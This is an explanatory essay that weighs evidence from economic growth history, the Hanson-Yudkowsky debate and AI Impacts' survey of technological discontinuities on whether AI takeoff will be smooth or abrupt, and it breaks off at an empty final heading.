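# Can the historical record tell us whether AI development will be smooth or abrupt?

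## What "smooth" and "abrupt" mean, and how the dispute began

Forecasters disagree about how artificial intelligence (AI) will go from roughly human ability to abilities far beyond it, a period they call the takeoff. Some expect a smooth trajectory, in which progress roughly follows earlier trends, even if those trends are fast. Others expect an abrupt trajectory, in which progress rises sharply above those trends. The usual reason for expecting an abrupt trajectory is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve AI systems, which then make further improvements.

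Nobody has observed a takeoff from start to finish, so both sides use records of economic growth, past inventions, the evolution of brains and the like. In late 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated what we can learn from such records in a long series of blog posts. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) reprints the posts with some of the comments ("foom" is slang for an AI improving its own capabilities very quickly). Their disagreement still shapes much of the debate about takeoff.

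### Jumps, faster growth and steep curves

A trend can break upward in two ways. The quantity can jump to a higher level, or it can start growing faster. Steep growth along a single accelerating curve can look similar, but it involves no break. The invented figures below represent yearly measurements of AI ability.

| | Year 0 | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
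| Earlier trend, continued | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
| Jump in level | 1 | 2 | 4 | 64 | 128 | 256 |
| Sudden rise in growth rate | 1 | 2 | 4 | 16 | 64 | 256 |
| Steep growth on one curve | 10 | 12 | 15 | 20 | 30 | 60 |

In the row with the jump, one advance raises the measure from 4 to 64, and the measure then goes back to doubling every year. In the row where the growth rate rises, no single year stands out as much, but the doubling time (the time a growing quantity takes to double) falls from a year to six months and stays there. Both rows reach 256 in year 5, so someone who had only the first three figures and the last could not tell which had happened. A year later the rows differ again, with the jump row at 512 and the other at 1,024.

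Each figure in the bottom row is 60 divided by the number of years left until year 6, so annual growth rises from 20% to 25%, 33%, 50% and then 100%. Mathematicians call this curve hyperbolic, and no real quantity can follow it forever, because it would reach infinity at year 6. Still, a forecaster who knew the formula could have predicted every figure. A forecaster who assumed steady growth of 20% would have expected about 25 in year 5 and seen the actual figure of 60 as a break in the trend. So a path is smooth or abrupt only relative to some earlier trend, and people can disagree about what that trend was.

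Whether progress looks abrupt can depend on the curve it is compared with. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), a survey of past technological trends, includes the size of the Royal Navy's largest warships between 1637 and 1876. Compared with straight lines or exponential curves, the ships' tonnage was between ten and a hundred years ahead of trend on eleven occasions, and their displacement on six. Neither measure was ever more than ten years ahead of a hyperbolic curve.

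An advance of this kind is called a discontinuity. It is a single advance that exceeds the earlier trend, and its size is measured in years of progress at the earlier rate. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* gives an example in which the last reading, five years ago, was 600 units, and progress had been running at two units a year. A new invention now reaches 800. Those 200 units amount to a hundred years of progress in five years, so the discontinuity is 95 years. In the survey, discontinuities of ten to a hundred years count as moderate, and those of a hundred years or more count as large. By the same arithmetic, the jump in the table is a discontinuity of three years, because four years of doublings happened in one.

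A faster growth rate is harder to spot, because its first data point may look just like a jump. The researchers at AI Impacts therefore don't change their estimate of future progress after one surprising advance, but they start a new trend after two in a row. The two kinds of break can occur together or separately. In 1987 a new material put the record temperature for superconductors 140 years ahead of its trend, and the record then rose by 5.7 kelvin a year, up from 0.41. The land speed record went from rising 1.8 miles per hour a year to rising 164 soon after the first jet-propelled car, but AI Impacts found no discontinuity of more than ten years when it measured all the records against linear trends.

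Whether a trajectory is smooth or abrupt doesn't determine how fast events happen. A quantity that has doubled every month for ten years, and continues to, is on a smooth trajectory, though few institutions could keep up with it. If a quantity's doubling time fell from a thousand years to a hundred, that would be a break from the trend, but hardly anyone alive at the time would notice.

An abrupt takeoff also does not need a single winner. In the debate, Hanson treated this as a question of how much competitors differ, which depends partly on how easily they can copy each other. He noted that our form of life seems to have eliminated all trace of any other on Earth, whereas farming and industry came with far smaller gaps between the leaders and the rest, mainly because information leaked more easily. Even with these smaller gaps, industry changed the growth rate of the world economy.

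### Good's argument

The idea that self-improving machines would break the trend is older than the debate. The statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs, wrote in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959) that people could use a good enough machine to design an even better one, and that an "explosion" would follow. The version usually cited is from Good's 1965 article, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, which defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human. Because designing machines is one of those activities, Good argued, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion that left human intelligence far behind, and people would never need to invent anything else.

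The philosopher David Chalmers (2010) made the middle step explicit in *The Singularity*. He reasoned that a machine more intelligent than humans will also be better than humans at designing machines, so it can design one more intelligent than any machine humans can design. If humans designed the first machine, then it can design one more intelligent than itself, and the same reasoning applies to whatever it designs.

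Chalmers distinguished this from a speed explosion. Suppose human-level AIs design computer chips and double the chips' speed every two years, as the AIs experience time. The first doubling takes two calendar years. The AIs then run twice as fast on the new chips, so the next doubling takes one year, then six months, then three. Infinitely many doublings would take four years in total, though physical limits would stop the process early. Either explosion could happen without the other. For example, machines might get faster without getting cleverer.

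Good's passage describes a mechanism by which each machine may be able to improve on the last, but not how large each improvement would be or how much work it would take. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) introduced this gap using the first nuclear reactor, built in Chicago in 1942, though he denied that he was arguing by analogy. Physicists describe a reactor by a number k, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to. When k is below one, the reaction dies away. The Chicago pile had a k of 1.0006, and its output doubled every two minutes.

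Let k be the further improvement an AI can find by using one unit of improvement. If k is 0.5, the gains run 1, 0.5, 0.25 and so on, and never add up to more than 2. If k is 1.1, each round of gains is larger than the one before. Yudkowsky called the outcome with k below 1 a fizzle. With k slightly above 1, the whole economy would gradually speed up, and he took this to be roughly Hanson's position. With k far above 1, the result would be Good's explosion. Good's claim that an explosion would "unquestionably" happen therefore depended on the value of k, which nobody had measured.

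### The outside view and the inside view

Forecasters have two broad ways to estimate something they cannot measure. Taking the outside view means judging a case by how similar past cases, called its reference class, turned out. Taking the inside view means judging a case by its own workings, such as its plan, parts and the causes at work in it.

The standard illustration is an experiment on Christmas shopping, which Yudkowsky (2010) recounted in *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter*. One group described in detail where, when and how they would shop, and on average expected to finish more than a week before Christmas. Another group was asked only when they expected to finish, and on average said four days before. Both groups finished about three days before Christmas, so the group that planned in detail made the worse forecast. Japanese students likewise expected to finish essays ten days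 before the deadline but finished one day before, which is also when they said they had finished similar work in the past.

The psychologists Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, found the same optimism across academic and everyday tasks. Their subjects based their predictions on their plans and neglected relevant past experience. They underestimated their own completion times but not other people's.

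The inside view has successes too. In his 2008 dialogue *The Outside View's Domain*, Yudkowsky gave the example of the engineers who designed the first craft to land on the Moon. They had no record of earlier landings, but they understood each part well enough to calculate what the whole craft would do. In his account, the outside view works for tasks that people have repeated many times under much the same conditions. For example, one Christmas helps predict the next but is little help in predicting how long a textbook will take.

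Hanson and Yudkowsky had disagreed since at least October 2005 about which sort of case the arrival of advanced AI is. In *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, a message to a mailing list, Hanson (2005) asked whether people overestimate technical change because they imagine the process behind an innovation instead of looking at how long similar innovations took. Yudkowsky answered that no outside view of AI's arrival exists. He argued that the method needs many cases of nearly the same thing, and that someone who assembles a reference class after forming the question will pick cases that suit the answer he already has in mind. Hanson replied that one can do statistics on any dataset, and that the inside view is so often bad that even a crude outside view typically improves on it. He proposed collecting past predictions of supposedly unprecedented events and counting how many came true.

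Both had a point, and the problem Yudkowsky described did arise. In his 2010 essay he called it "reference class tennis". One writer had classed the intelligence explosion with prophecies of a new world, which had allegedly never come true. Hanson classed it with the arrival of farming and industry. Yudkowsky said that, if forced to choose, he would pick the origin of life and the shift from evolution to human design. Each class gives a different forecast, and the method gives no way to choose between them. Hanson objected in the comments that the two views lie on a continuum, and that we should ask how well earlier use has grounded any set of concepts. That is a better question than which view to take, but it leaves open what counts as good grounding for something new.

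### The exchange of 2008

Hanson opened the 2008 debate on 12 November with an imaginary company, UberTool, that plans to improve a set of tools, use them to improve each other, and keep the results to itself until it can take over most industries. His real example was Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse, who saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools and led a team that pursued this idea for years. The team produced working hypertext and a famous demonstration in 1968, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and displaced hardly anything. Hanson argued that most tools need thousands of small insights from a large community, and he asked why a small team of AIs should do better than Engelbart's. Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's loop was too weak. He thought the important factor was how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input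 to its own improvement, and that this explained why human brains took over and Engelbart did not.

When the two met at a conference in Oxford before the debate, Hanson suggested using production functions, the formulas economists use to relate output to inputs. He then proposed checking whether Yudkowsky's theory fitted past growth curves. In a post of 18 November, Yudkowsky admitted that the proposal had surprised him, because it had never occurred to him that his view should yield quantitative predictions. That seemed to him like something only an economist would try. He was willing to forecast that progress would speed up, but not by how much.

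Hanson expected, from a handful of earlier changes in growth rate, another that would leave the economy doubling within weeks, which is abrupt by any of the definitions above. But he doubted that one AI would go suddenly from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. He put the chance of that below 1% and took Yudkowsky to put it above 10%.

This exchange raises three questions. Can anyone test a theory like Yudkowsky's against the record of past growth? How much less evidence, if any, does a forecast need when it gives only the direction or kind of change, without dates or rates? And what supports a forecast that has no numbers?

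Answering these questions requires a way to measure evidence. A likelihood ratio is how many times more probable an observation is under one hypothesis than under another, and each doubling of the ratio adds one bit of evidence. Suppose a certain burst of AI progress has a 40% probability if takeoff will be abrupt and a 10% probability if it will be smooth. The ratio is four, or two bits, so someone who thought the two hypotheses equally likely should now give the abrupt one odds of four to one, or a probability of 80%. If the burst had been 40% likely under both hypotheses, it would not be evidence for either, however impressive it looked.

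By this measure the gap between Hanson and Yudkowsky was small. If the figures are taken as exactly 1% and 10%, the odds are 1 to 99 and 1 to 9, which differ by a factor of eleven, or about three and a half bits. Four independent observations, each twice as probable on Yudkowsky's theory as on Hanson's, would more than close that gap. But counting any observation this way requires knowing how probable the theory makes it, and Yudkowsky had just explained that his theory did not provide numbers.

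## What the record of economic growth can and cannot predict

Unlike Yudkowsky, Hanson had numbers. Ten years before the debate, his paper *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 1998) described two million years of economic history as a short series of growth modes, long periods of exponential growth at a roughly constant rate. He then worked out what the next mode would look like if it resembled the earlier ones.

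### Hanson's growth modes

Nobody measured world output before the last century or two. For earlier dates, the economic historian Brad De Long took population estimates and inferred output per person from population growth rates. Hanson replaced De Long's oldest population figures with newer ones from genetic research. The resulting series has 54 data points, which express world output as the number of people it could have supported at subsistence level.

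Hanson first tried adding several exponential curves together. A curve that starts tiny but grows quickly eventually overtakes the largest one, and the growth rate of the total rises. A sum of four curves fit the data with an average error of 1.8%. He placed the growth of animal brains, whose maximum size doubled about every 34 million years, before these four. The table gives his estimates from May 2000, with the speed-ups rounded. The last two columns come from a second model, which he preferred.

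| Growth mode | Doubling time (sum of four curves) | Speed-up over previous mode | Doubling time (preferred model) | Speed-up over previous mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | 34 million years | | 34 million years | |
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 150 times | 224,000 years | 150 times |
| Farming | 860 years | 270 times | 909 years | 250 times |
| Unnamed, from 1730 | 58 years | 15 times | | |
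| Industry | 15 years | 4 times | 6.3 years | 140 times |
| Next mode, if the pattern holds | 3 weeks to 4 years | 4 to 270 times | 1.3 to 2.3 weeks | 140 to 250 times |

Hanson found the mode that began in 1730 hard to interpret. It seemed to appear only because the Industrial Revolution happened more slowly than a plain sum of growth curves allows. His second model therefore has three curves and lets each transition be sudden or gradual. It combines an old curve x and a new curve y as (x^a + y^a)^(1/a), where he fitted a to the data. The growth rate of the result is an average of the two curves' growth rates, weighted by x^a and y^a.

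When the new curve is a tenth as high as the old one, the new growth rate has a weight of only 0.4% if a is 2.4, the value Hanson found for farming, but 45% if a is 0.094, the value for industry. So in this model farming took over suddenly and industry gradually. Hanson thought this made sense, because farming and hunting competed for land and labour, whereas better farming freed workers for industry.

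Hanson assumed in his forecast that the next speed-up would resemble the earlier ones. Dividing the 6.3-year doubling time by each speed-up in his preferred model gives new doubling times of 1.3, 2.1 and 2.3 weeks. In his example using the 2.3-week figure, the new growth mode first becomes noticeable in 2041. If nothing slows it down, by 2047 the economy has grown by a larger factor than it did in the previous two million years.

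The date of the transition was much less certain. If the industrial era had ended after producing as much growth as the hunting or farming era, the next growth mode would have begun in 1976 or 1996. A comparison with the era of brain growth gives 2072, and another way of counting gives dates from 2067 to 2120.

The narrow range of one to two weeks for the next growth mode's doubling time came largely from the choice of model. The two models have the same number of adjustable parameters and almost equal average errors, at 1.8% and 1.7%. Yet under the plain sum, the longest possible doubling time for the next mode is about seventy times the shortest. The past speed-ups look alike only in the preferred model, and three of them would be too few to support a narrow range in any case.

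Hanson's forecasts changed from version to version. In *Long-Run Growth Trends*, a June 1998 mailing list message, Hanson (1998) expected a doubling time between one month and four years, perhaps within the next 50 years. *Is a singularity just around the corner* (1998), published the same month, put a switch to fast growth about a century and a half away. In May 2000, the abstract of the growth-modes paper mentioned a doubling time of weeks. By December, Hanson (2000) had changed this to days, and he wrote that the record only "weakly suggests" it.

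In his June 2008 post *Outside View of the Singularity*, Hanson estimated that the economy's next doubling time would be a week to a month, after a transition of a few years at most. Yudkowsky quoted this in an exchange the two later reprinted, and asked how surprised Hanson would be if the series of growth accelerations didn't continue. Hanson put the chance of that at between a quarter and a half.

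He gave the same range that month in *Economics Of The Singularity* (IEEE Spectrum, 2008), but the article's figures don't quite produce it. The article says that output now doubles about every 15 years and that the last two transitions sped up growth by factors of 60 and 250. Dividing 15 years by those factors gives three months and three weeks. Dividing the preferred model's 6.3-year doubling time instead gives about five and a half weeks and nine days, which is much closer to the published range.

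Hanson also tested his models by fitting them to the data up to 1900 and forecasting the next century. The plain sum predicted 35-fold growth in output, close to the actual 37-fold. The preferred model predicted only 22-fold growth, because it put the midpoint of the industrial transition around 2060 instead of 2020. Hanson concluded that estimates of timing are less reliable than estimates of growth rates. But industrialization was well under way by 1900, so the test involved forecasting the rest of a transition that had already started, which is easier than foreseeing a new one.

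The years since 2000 provide another test. In the preferred model, the industrial curve catches up with the older economy in 2020. At that point the growth rate is halfway between the two curves' rates, so output should double in about twelve and a half years, with the doubling time still falling. World output actually grew by roughly 3 to 4% a year in the 2010s, a rate that doubles it in about 20 years. The plain sum implies about 15 years, which is also too short but closer. The preferred model, which produced the two-week forecast, has therefore done worse than the plain sum in both tests.

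The method can also be tested on the one transition with good records. An economist in 1700 who knew the preferred model's figures for brains, hunting and farming could have divided farming's doubling time of 909 years by the factor of each earlier speed-up, and predicted a new mode in which output doubled every four to six years. Growth did speed up enormously, but the doubling time settled at about 15 years, roughly three times as long as predicted.

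### One accelerating curve

The same history may contain no separate modes at all. If a larger population produces more inventions, and inventions allow a larger population, growth speeds up continuously. The simplest version makes the growth rate proportional to some power b of the level:

growth rate = a × level^b

Growth is exponential when b is zero and follows the hyperbolic curve from the previous section when b is above zero. The time left before that curve reaches infinity is 1 divided by the product of b and the current growth rate. If b is 1 and growth is 2% a year, that is 50 years.

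*1960: The Year The Singularity Was Cancelled* (2019), an essay on the blog Slate Star Codex, imagines a world of 100 million people in AD 1 whose population at first takes 1,000 years to double. If each doubling takes half as long as the one before, as in Chalmers's speed explosion, the population reaches 200 million in 1001, 400 million in 1501 and infinity in 2001.

In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted world population to a curve that reaches infinity on 13 November 2026. The curve closely matched estimates of past population, but population growth then stopped following it. Johansen and Sornette (2000), in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, noted that the population growth rate had peaked in 1970. They still found that population and economic output had both accelerated for most of recorded history, and estimated that the curves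 would reach infinity in 2052, give or take ten years. They read the slowdown as a sign that the world was already moving into a new regime.

Hanson fitted a hyperbolic curve to his output data. It reached infinity in 2004, and its average error was 10%, more than five times that of his four exponentials. But the exponentials had an advantage, because four of them have many more adjustable parameters than one hyperbola. A fairer test would refit both models every hundred years, using only the data available up to then, and score their forecasts for the following century.

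The economist David Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), written for the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving (then called Open Philanthropy), adds chance to the hyperbolic approach. His technical paper, *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020), gives the mathematics. In his model, growth tends to speed up as output rises, but random shocks push output above or below its expected path, and their effects carry forward. The model therefore gives a probability distribution for output at each date, based on its level at an earlier date. A run of good or bad luck can bring an explosion forward or delay it.

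Roodman estimated the model from world output since 10,000 BC. In simulations that start from 2019, output almost always explodes, reaching infinity at a median date of 2047. Roodman called this implausible but did not think it made the approach useless. When he let the economy use up natural resources, output no longer went to infinity, and an explosion could end in a collapse. He concluded that the world economy tends towards instability over the long run and that a wide range of futures is credible.

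This model gave only about a 10% chance to growth as fast as that of the Industrial Revolution. Growth over the last 30 years was below the model's median prediction, at around the 25th percentile. Because the model includes randomness, one unlikely outcome is no objection to it. But it gave too little probability to fast growth for a long stretch after the Industrial Revolution, then too much in recent decades, which suggests that something other than independent shocks affected growth.

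In the newer version, Roodman (2026), most observations fall between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the model's predictions. If the predicted distributions were right, only about a fifth would. The model seems to overestimate how random growth was in ordinary periods. The median predicted date for an explosion is still 2047.

Hanson's modes and Roodman's curve both suggest that growth will speed up again, but whether that would count as abrupt depends on the model. A new mode in Hanson's model would be a sharp break from the industrial trend, while a speed-up in Roodman's would return the economy to its long-run path, from which the steady growth of recent decades is a departure. Holden Karnofsky, in *A Note on Historical Economic Growth*, thought it beyond dispute that growth has been far faster since the Industrial Revolution than before, but accepted that either continuous acceleration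 or a new mode could explain this.

### How much of the record anyone measured

The population estimates for the hunting era are based on very little evidence. Hanson's series has about ten thousand people two million years ago and half a million around 750,000 BC. His magazine article gives about four million at the start of farming. An exponential curve can pass close to all three figures, but so can many other curves. The genetic study behind the earliest figure could not reject exponential growth, which means only that the evidence was too weak to rule it out.

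For most of the series, "output" also restates population. The speed-up from brains to hunting even compares the size of animals' brains with the number of people. Hanson included brains as a reference and warned that they do not translate directly into output.

The case for a single accelerating growth curve may not depend much on the oldest estimates. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* plotted the economy's doubling time against its size and reported that its overall conclusions did not seem sensitive to the figures from before 10,000 BC. The figures for the farming era matter more because they cover most of the period in which growth is supposed to have been accelerating.

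Ben Garfinkel examined those figures in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity* (2020) to see whether the growth rate had tended to rise in proportion to the size of the economy since the beginning of farming. He found that many of the published estimates were little better than guesses, and that other data, including archaeological evidence, gave no clear support for the pattern. In his view, the only change in growth we can be confident about is the acceleration in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution.

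Guesses about ancient populations can also produce a pattern by accident. If a historian fills the gap between estimates for two distant dates by assuming steady growth, someone who later fits a curve to the series will find steady growth. *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023), a background report for What We Owe the Future, a book on the long-term future, was mainly meant to find the most accurate and extensive datasets. But its related questions included the basic one of whether farming made populations grow faster.

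If Garfinkel is right, both readings lose most of their support. Hanson's forecast depends on comparing several accelerations in growth, and there would be only one. The case for a hyperbolic curve depends on growth having risen gradually before industrialization. Without that gradual rise, the curve is hard to distinguish from a single jump. The record would then show a large acceleration over a few centuries, followed by fairly steady growth since 1950.

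In the discussion under Garfinkel's post, one reader defended such models as outside views, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky had shown can reduce our ignorance. The reader made this claim only for the immediate future, whereas Hanson and Roodman are forecasting several decades ahead from events centuries or millennia apart.

### Why the modes all point upward

Even on Garfinkel's reading, in which the change took centuries, the record does not favour smoothness. A forecast based on the farming trend would still have failed badly. Someone in 1700 who extended it would have expected world output to double once by about 2600, but by Hanson's count it had doubled ten times by 2008.

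However, the direction of each transition is not separate evidence that the next one will also be upward. In a sum of exponential curves, the fastest-growing curve makes up a growing share of the total, so the total's growth rate can only rise. The same is true of Hanson's preferred model with the values he found. Neither model could have shown a fast mode giving way to a slower one, whatever the data looked like.

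Roodman notes several slowdowns, each of which ended with a burst of innovation. Slowdowns appear as errors in Hanson's models, and he reports that the main errors came from swings with a period of roughly 500 to 1,500 years. So if economic history contained a slower growth mode, his method would have treated it as noise.

Hanson also chose which events to count, and a different list would give different intervals and speed-ups, and therefore a different forecast. One reader of Yudkowsky's post *The Weak Inside View* (2008) listed other events that might have changed growth rates, including multicellular life, sexual reproduction, the first tools and writing. Another replied that Hanson was using the best data available and that these changes were hard to see in that data. A third said that the earlier events happened before Hanson's data began.

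A list of past accelerations also can't show how likely AI, or any other innovation, is to cause a new one, because it leaves out the major innovations that didn't. Hanson observed that fire, writing, computers and plastics were all great innovations but did not start new growth modes. An estimate of how often major innovations speed up the whole economy has to count these too. The list can still suggest how large such a speed-up might be.

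The economy now grows far faster than it did a thousand years ago, however we divide up the time between, so Hanson's choices did not create the recent speed-up he includes. This speed-up is good evidence against the claim that growth rates cannot change much. It is weaker evidence that they will change again, and it gives almost no evidence about whether they will do so in the next few decades.

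### From past growth to AI

Hanson's dates and growth rates do not identify what would start the next growth mode, so in the magazine article he added a causal argument about what drives growth. He argued that no improvement to a single industry would be enough, because farming, mining, energy and transport each make up only a small part of a rich economy. Even a revolution in manufacturing would affect less than 10% of American output. But wages make up about two-thirds of income in rich countries, so machines that could do most human work would affect nearly everything.

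Hanson gave three reasons why such machines would speed up growth. Factories could make new workers much faster than people can raise and train children. The cost of those workers would fall as quickly as the cost of computing. As the economy came to depend on computers, more resources would go into improving them. These reasons don't depend on the pattern Hanson found in past growth, which could be real even if AI doesn't continue it.

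Tom Davidson made a more modest argument from history in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth* (Coefficient Giving, 2021). He defined explosive growth as more than 30% a year, a doubling time of about two years and eight months. By comparison, a two-week doubling time would make the economy tens of millions of times larger in a year. Davidson argued that even people who distrust every detailed model of growth should give some probability to explosive growth, because growth has sped up a great deal before and we don't fully understand why.

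This argument doesn't depend on exact growth modes or a hyperbolic curve, so most of Garfinkel's criticism doesn't apply to it. However, it doesn't give a particular probability, and someone who puts a lot of weight on the steady growth since 1950 could reasonably choose a low one.

Davidson also argued that if AI can replace workers, growth can lead to more growth, because more output pays for more machines, which produce more output. Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* objects that such results depend on a "knife edge". Suppose output is proportional to capital raised to some power, and people invest a fixed share of it. If the power is exactly 1, the growth rate is constant. If it is slightly higher, output reaches infinity in a finite time, and if it is slightly lower, the growth rate gradually falls toward zero.

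The objection works well against predictions of infinite growth, since nobody knows the power precisely enough to support them. It is much weaker against predictions of a large but temporary speed-up. With the power at 0.95, the growth rate of capital falls by only 29% as capital increases a thousandfold. Such an economy could grow explosively for a long time before diminishing returns slowed it much.

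In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), the economist William Nordhaus looked for signs in recent data that explosive growth was approaching. In his model, growth takes off once information technology can substitute easily enough for other inputs. If that were happening, productivity growth should be rising, and capital should be taking a larger share of income. Capital's share had risen, but productivity growth had not, and Nordhaus concluded from his full set of tests that explosive growth was not near.

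Those tests used data from before the current generation of AI systems. They would also give little warning of a transition like the one in Hanson's illustration, in which the growth rate is less than 0.4% above its old level in 2040 and only 6% above it in 2041. A growth rate of 4% a year would rise to less than 4.02% in 2040 and to 4.24% in 2041, changes far too small to distinguish from an ordinary good year.

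## Past jumps in technology as a base rate

The world economy has sped up too few times to provide a reliable base rate, the share of past cases in which something happened. The history of technology has many more cases. Anyone who predicts an abrupt rise in AI needs a stronger specific reason if new technologies almost never leap ahead of earlier trends than if they often do. AI Impacts surveyed such leaps, which it calls discontinuities, to find out how common they are and whether anything predicts them.

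### What the survey found

The researchers gathered around ninety suggestions of technologies that might have advanced abruptly. Many came from questions on Facebook and Quora, or from people hoping to claim a cash bounty. The researchers dropped many suggestions because they couldn't find historical data for them. The published results cover 38 trends in 21 areas, from bridge spans to deaths from syphilis.

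AI Impacts did not count a new record as a discontinuity if it only brought progress back to the expected trend. For example, a century without progress followed by a century's worth of expected progress all at once would not count.

Patchy data can make gradual progress look like a jump. Two cotton gins, from 1747 and 1788, appeared to be more than a thousand years ahead of trend, perhaps only because the researchers knew so little about earlier gins. So a researcher also judged which discontinuities were clear breaks from a well-established trend, and called those robust.

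Sixty-three events put some measure more than ten years ahead of its trend. Ten of them, listed below, produced robust discontinuities of more than 100 years, and five produced robust discontinuities of between ten and 100 years. The other 48 departed from trends too unclear for the departure to mean much.

| Event | Measure | Years ahead of trend |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of tallest structure | Over 1,000 |
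| SS *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Size of largest ship | About 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude reached by a man-made object | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of carrying a weapon across the Atlantic | 351 |
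| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Longest bridge span | Over 100 |
| First nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power per kilogram | About 7,000 |
| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of carrying a weapon across the Atlantic | About 500 |
| A new ceramic superconductor, 1987 | Highest superconducting temperature | 140 |

Some of these jumps had little practical effect. The *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, but it apparently never filled its holds and ran at a loss for years. The 1858 telegraph took 16 hours to send 98 words and failed after about a month. At that speed, a message of more than about 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by ship.

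### Nuclear weapons and particle accelerators

The largest discontinuity among the ten, nuclear weapons, is also the one people most often compare with AI. Engineers rate an explosive by how many kilograms of TNT it would take to match one kilogram of it. Before nuclear weapons, the best explosives took about a thousand years to go from roughly 0.5 to 2 on this scale, or one doubling every 500 years. The bomb that destroyed Nagasaki rated about 4,500, eleven doublings higher. At the earlier rate, that increase would have taken over 5,500 years.

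The fuller calculation in AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* puts the jump at about 7,000 years of progress at the previous rate. Using a straight line, or an exponential curve that leaves out early gunpowder, still gives more than 3,000 years, so the finding of a large jump doesn't depend on one particular choice of trend.

A comparison of costs gives no sign that the first nuclear weapons were cheaper than TNT for the same explosive power. Each early bomb cost about $335 million to make, in 2014 dollars, and had the power of about 20,000 tons of TNT, or $16,800 per ton. In 1920, TNT cost about $10,400 a ton in the same dollars. If we share the cost of the Manhattan Project among the nine bombs built by 1946, the nuclear figure rises to $111,000 per ton. The comparison is rough because the TNT price leaves out the rest of a conventional bomb.

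*The abruptness of nuclear weapons* compares the cost of killing people instead of the cost of explosive power. It puts the wartime bombs about level with firebombing, even after counting the cost of development. By 1950 nuclear weapons were about ten times cheaper on this measure. That is very fast progress, but it took five years and a much larger stockpile.

AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* offers a possible reason for the difference. People search hardest for improvements on the measures they care about most, and they usually find plenty of small ones. Armies cared about the weight of their explosives, but more about the cost of a given amount of destruction.

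Katja Grace (2015), in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity*, argued that the 1945 jump in explosive power had little to do with the effect Yudkowsky describes in his reactor analogy for self-improvement, where a slightly higher k turns a dying reaction into a growing one. Older explosives also worked by chain reactions. Nuclear bombs were so much stronger because nuclear reactions release far more energy than chemical ones, and no reactions in nature fall in between.

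Grace also considered whether the jump happened because the need for a critical mass ruled out weak nuclear bombs. Physicists discovered fission in 1938. Even if bombs had improved gradually from then until 1945, each year would have equaled roughly a thousand years of progress at the old rate. So the history of explosives doesn't support the idea that AI will take off at some critical level, an idea that depends on a comparison with a single reactor.

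High spending doesn't obviously explain the jump either. The United States spent roughly 1% of a year's GDP on the bomb, but AI Impacts' *What’s up with nuclear weapons?* raises the possibility that the country spent so much because physicists could already see how large the jump would be.

Particle accelerators, which physicists use to study matter by driving particles to very high speeds, had no comparable break. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in particle accelerator performance* (2020) tracks particle energy, collision energy, and the Lorentz factor, which rises steeply as a particle nears the speed of light. Each followed a single exponential curve, and no record came more than ten years ahead of the trend. But AI Impacts calculated all three measures from one published chart, so they are closer to one smooth case than to three.

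### How often technologies jump

Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32%, had at least one large robust discontinuity. AI Impacts treats its figures as a loose upper bound for technologies in general, because the researchers deliberately looked for trends that seemed likely to have a discontinuity. The figures could still be too low for some trends, which the researchers followed for only a short part of their history.

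The cases also overlap. Four of the ten events came from three measures of speed across the Atlantic, where the jumps occurred because planes improved gradually for sixteen years before they could fly that far. Grace (2020) pointed out that if the Wright brothers' first plane could have crossed the Atlantic in 1903, its speed of about 30 miles per hour would have put it only about six years ahead of the record for ocean liners. But planes didn't have the range until 1919, and by then they were about four times as fast as the fastest liner.

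Someone who also followed planes could have foreseen the jump in the Atlantic record, though it would have astonished someone who followed only that record. Grace thought the jump made by the first intercontinental missiles was foreseeable too, because a missile that travels that far, mostly unpowered, has to be extremely fast.

Discontinuities were also much more common in measures of a single product feature, such as the size of a ship or the height of a building. The survey's 16 measures of this kind averaged 4.6 discontinuities each, while the other 22 averaged 0.7. Even a famous invention may not cause a discontinuity. Penicillin caused none in American deaths from syphilis, which were already falling, and it seems to have improved on the previous drug mainly by being much less unpleasant to take.

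Even for the trends in the survey, the base rate depends on whether jumps are measured against time or against progress. Large robust discontinuities occurred about once per thousand years in each trend, which suggests a 1% chance in any given decade, but they accounted for about 14% of all the progress. The 1% figure is useful for forecasting the next ten years, and the 14% figure for forecasting whether a particular stretch of progress, such as the last step to human-level AI, will arrive in a jump. The two may give similar forecasts in a slow-moving field, but the 1% figure is far too low for a field that makes centuries of ordinary progress in a decade.

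In *A prior for technological discontinuities*, Nuño Sempere tried to avoid hand-picking cases by looking at 50 technologies that he considered roughly a random sample. Between four and twelve of them had a big discontinuity, depending on how strictly he counted, which gives a base rate of 8% to 24%. His checks on each technology were much less thorough than those of AI Impacts, but his sample is better suited to estimating a frequency.

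### Whether AI is an exception

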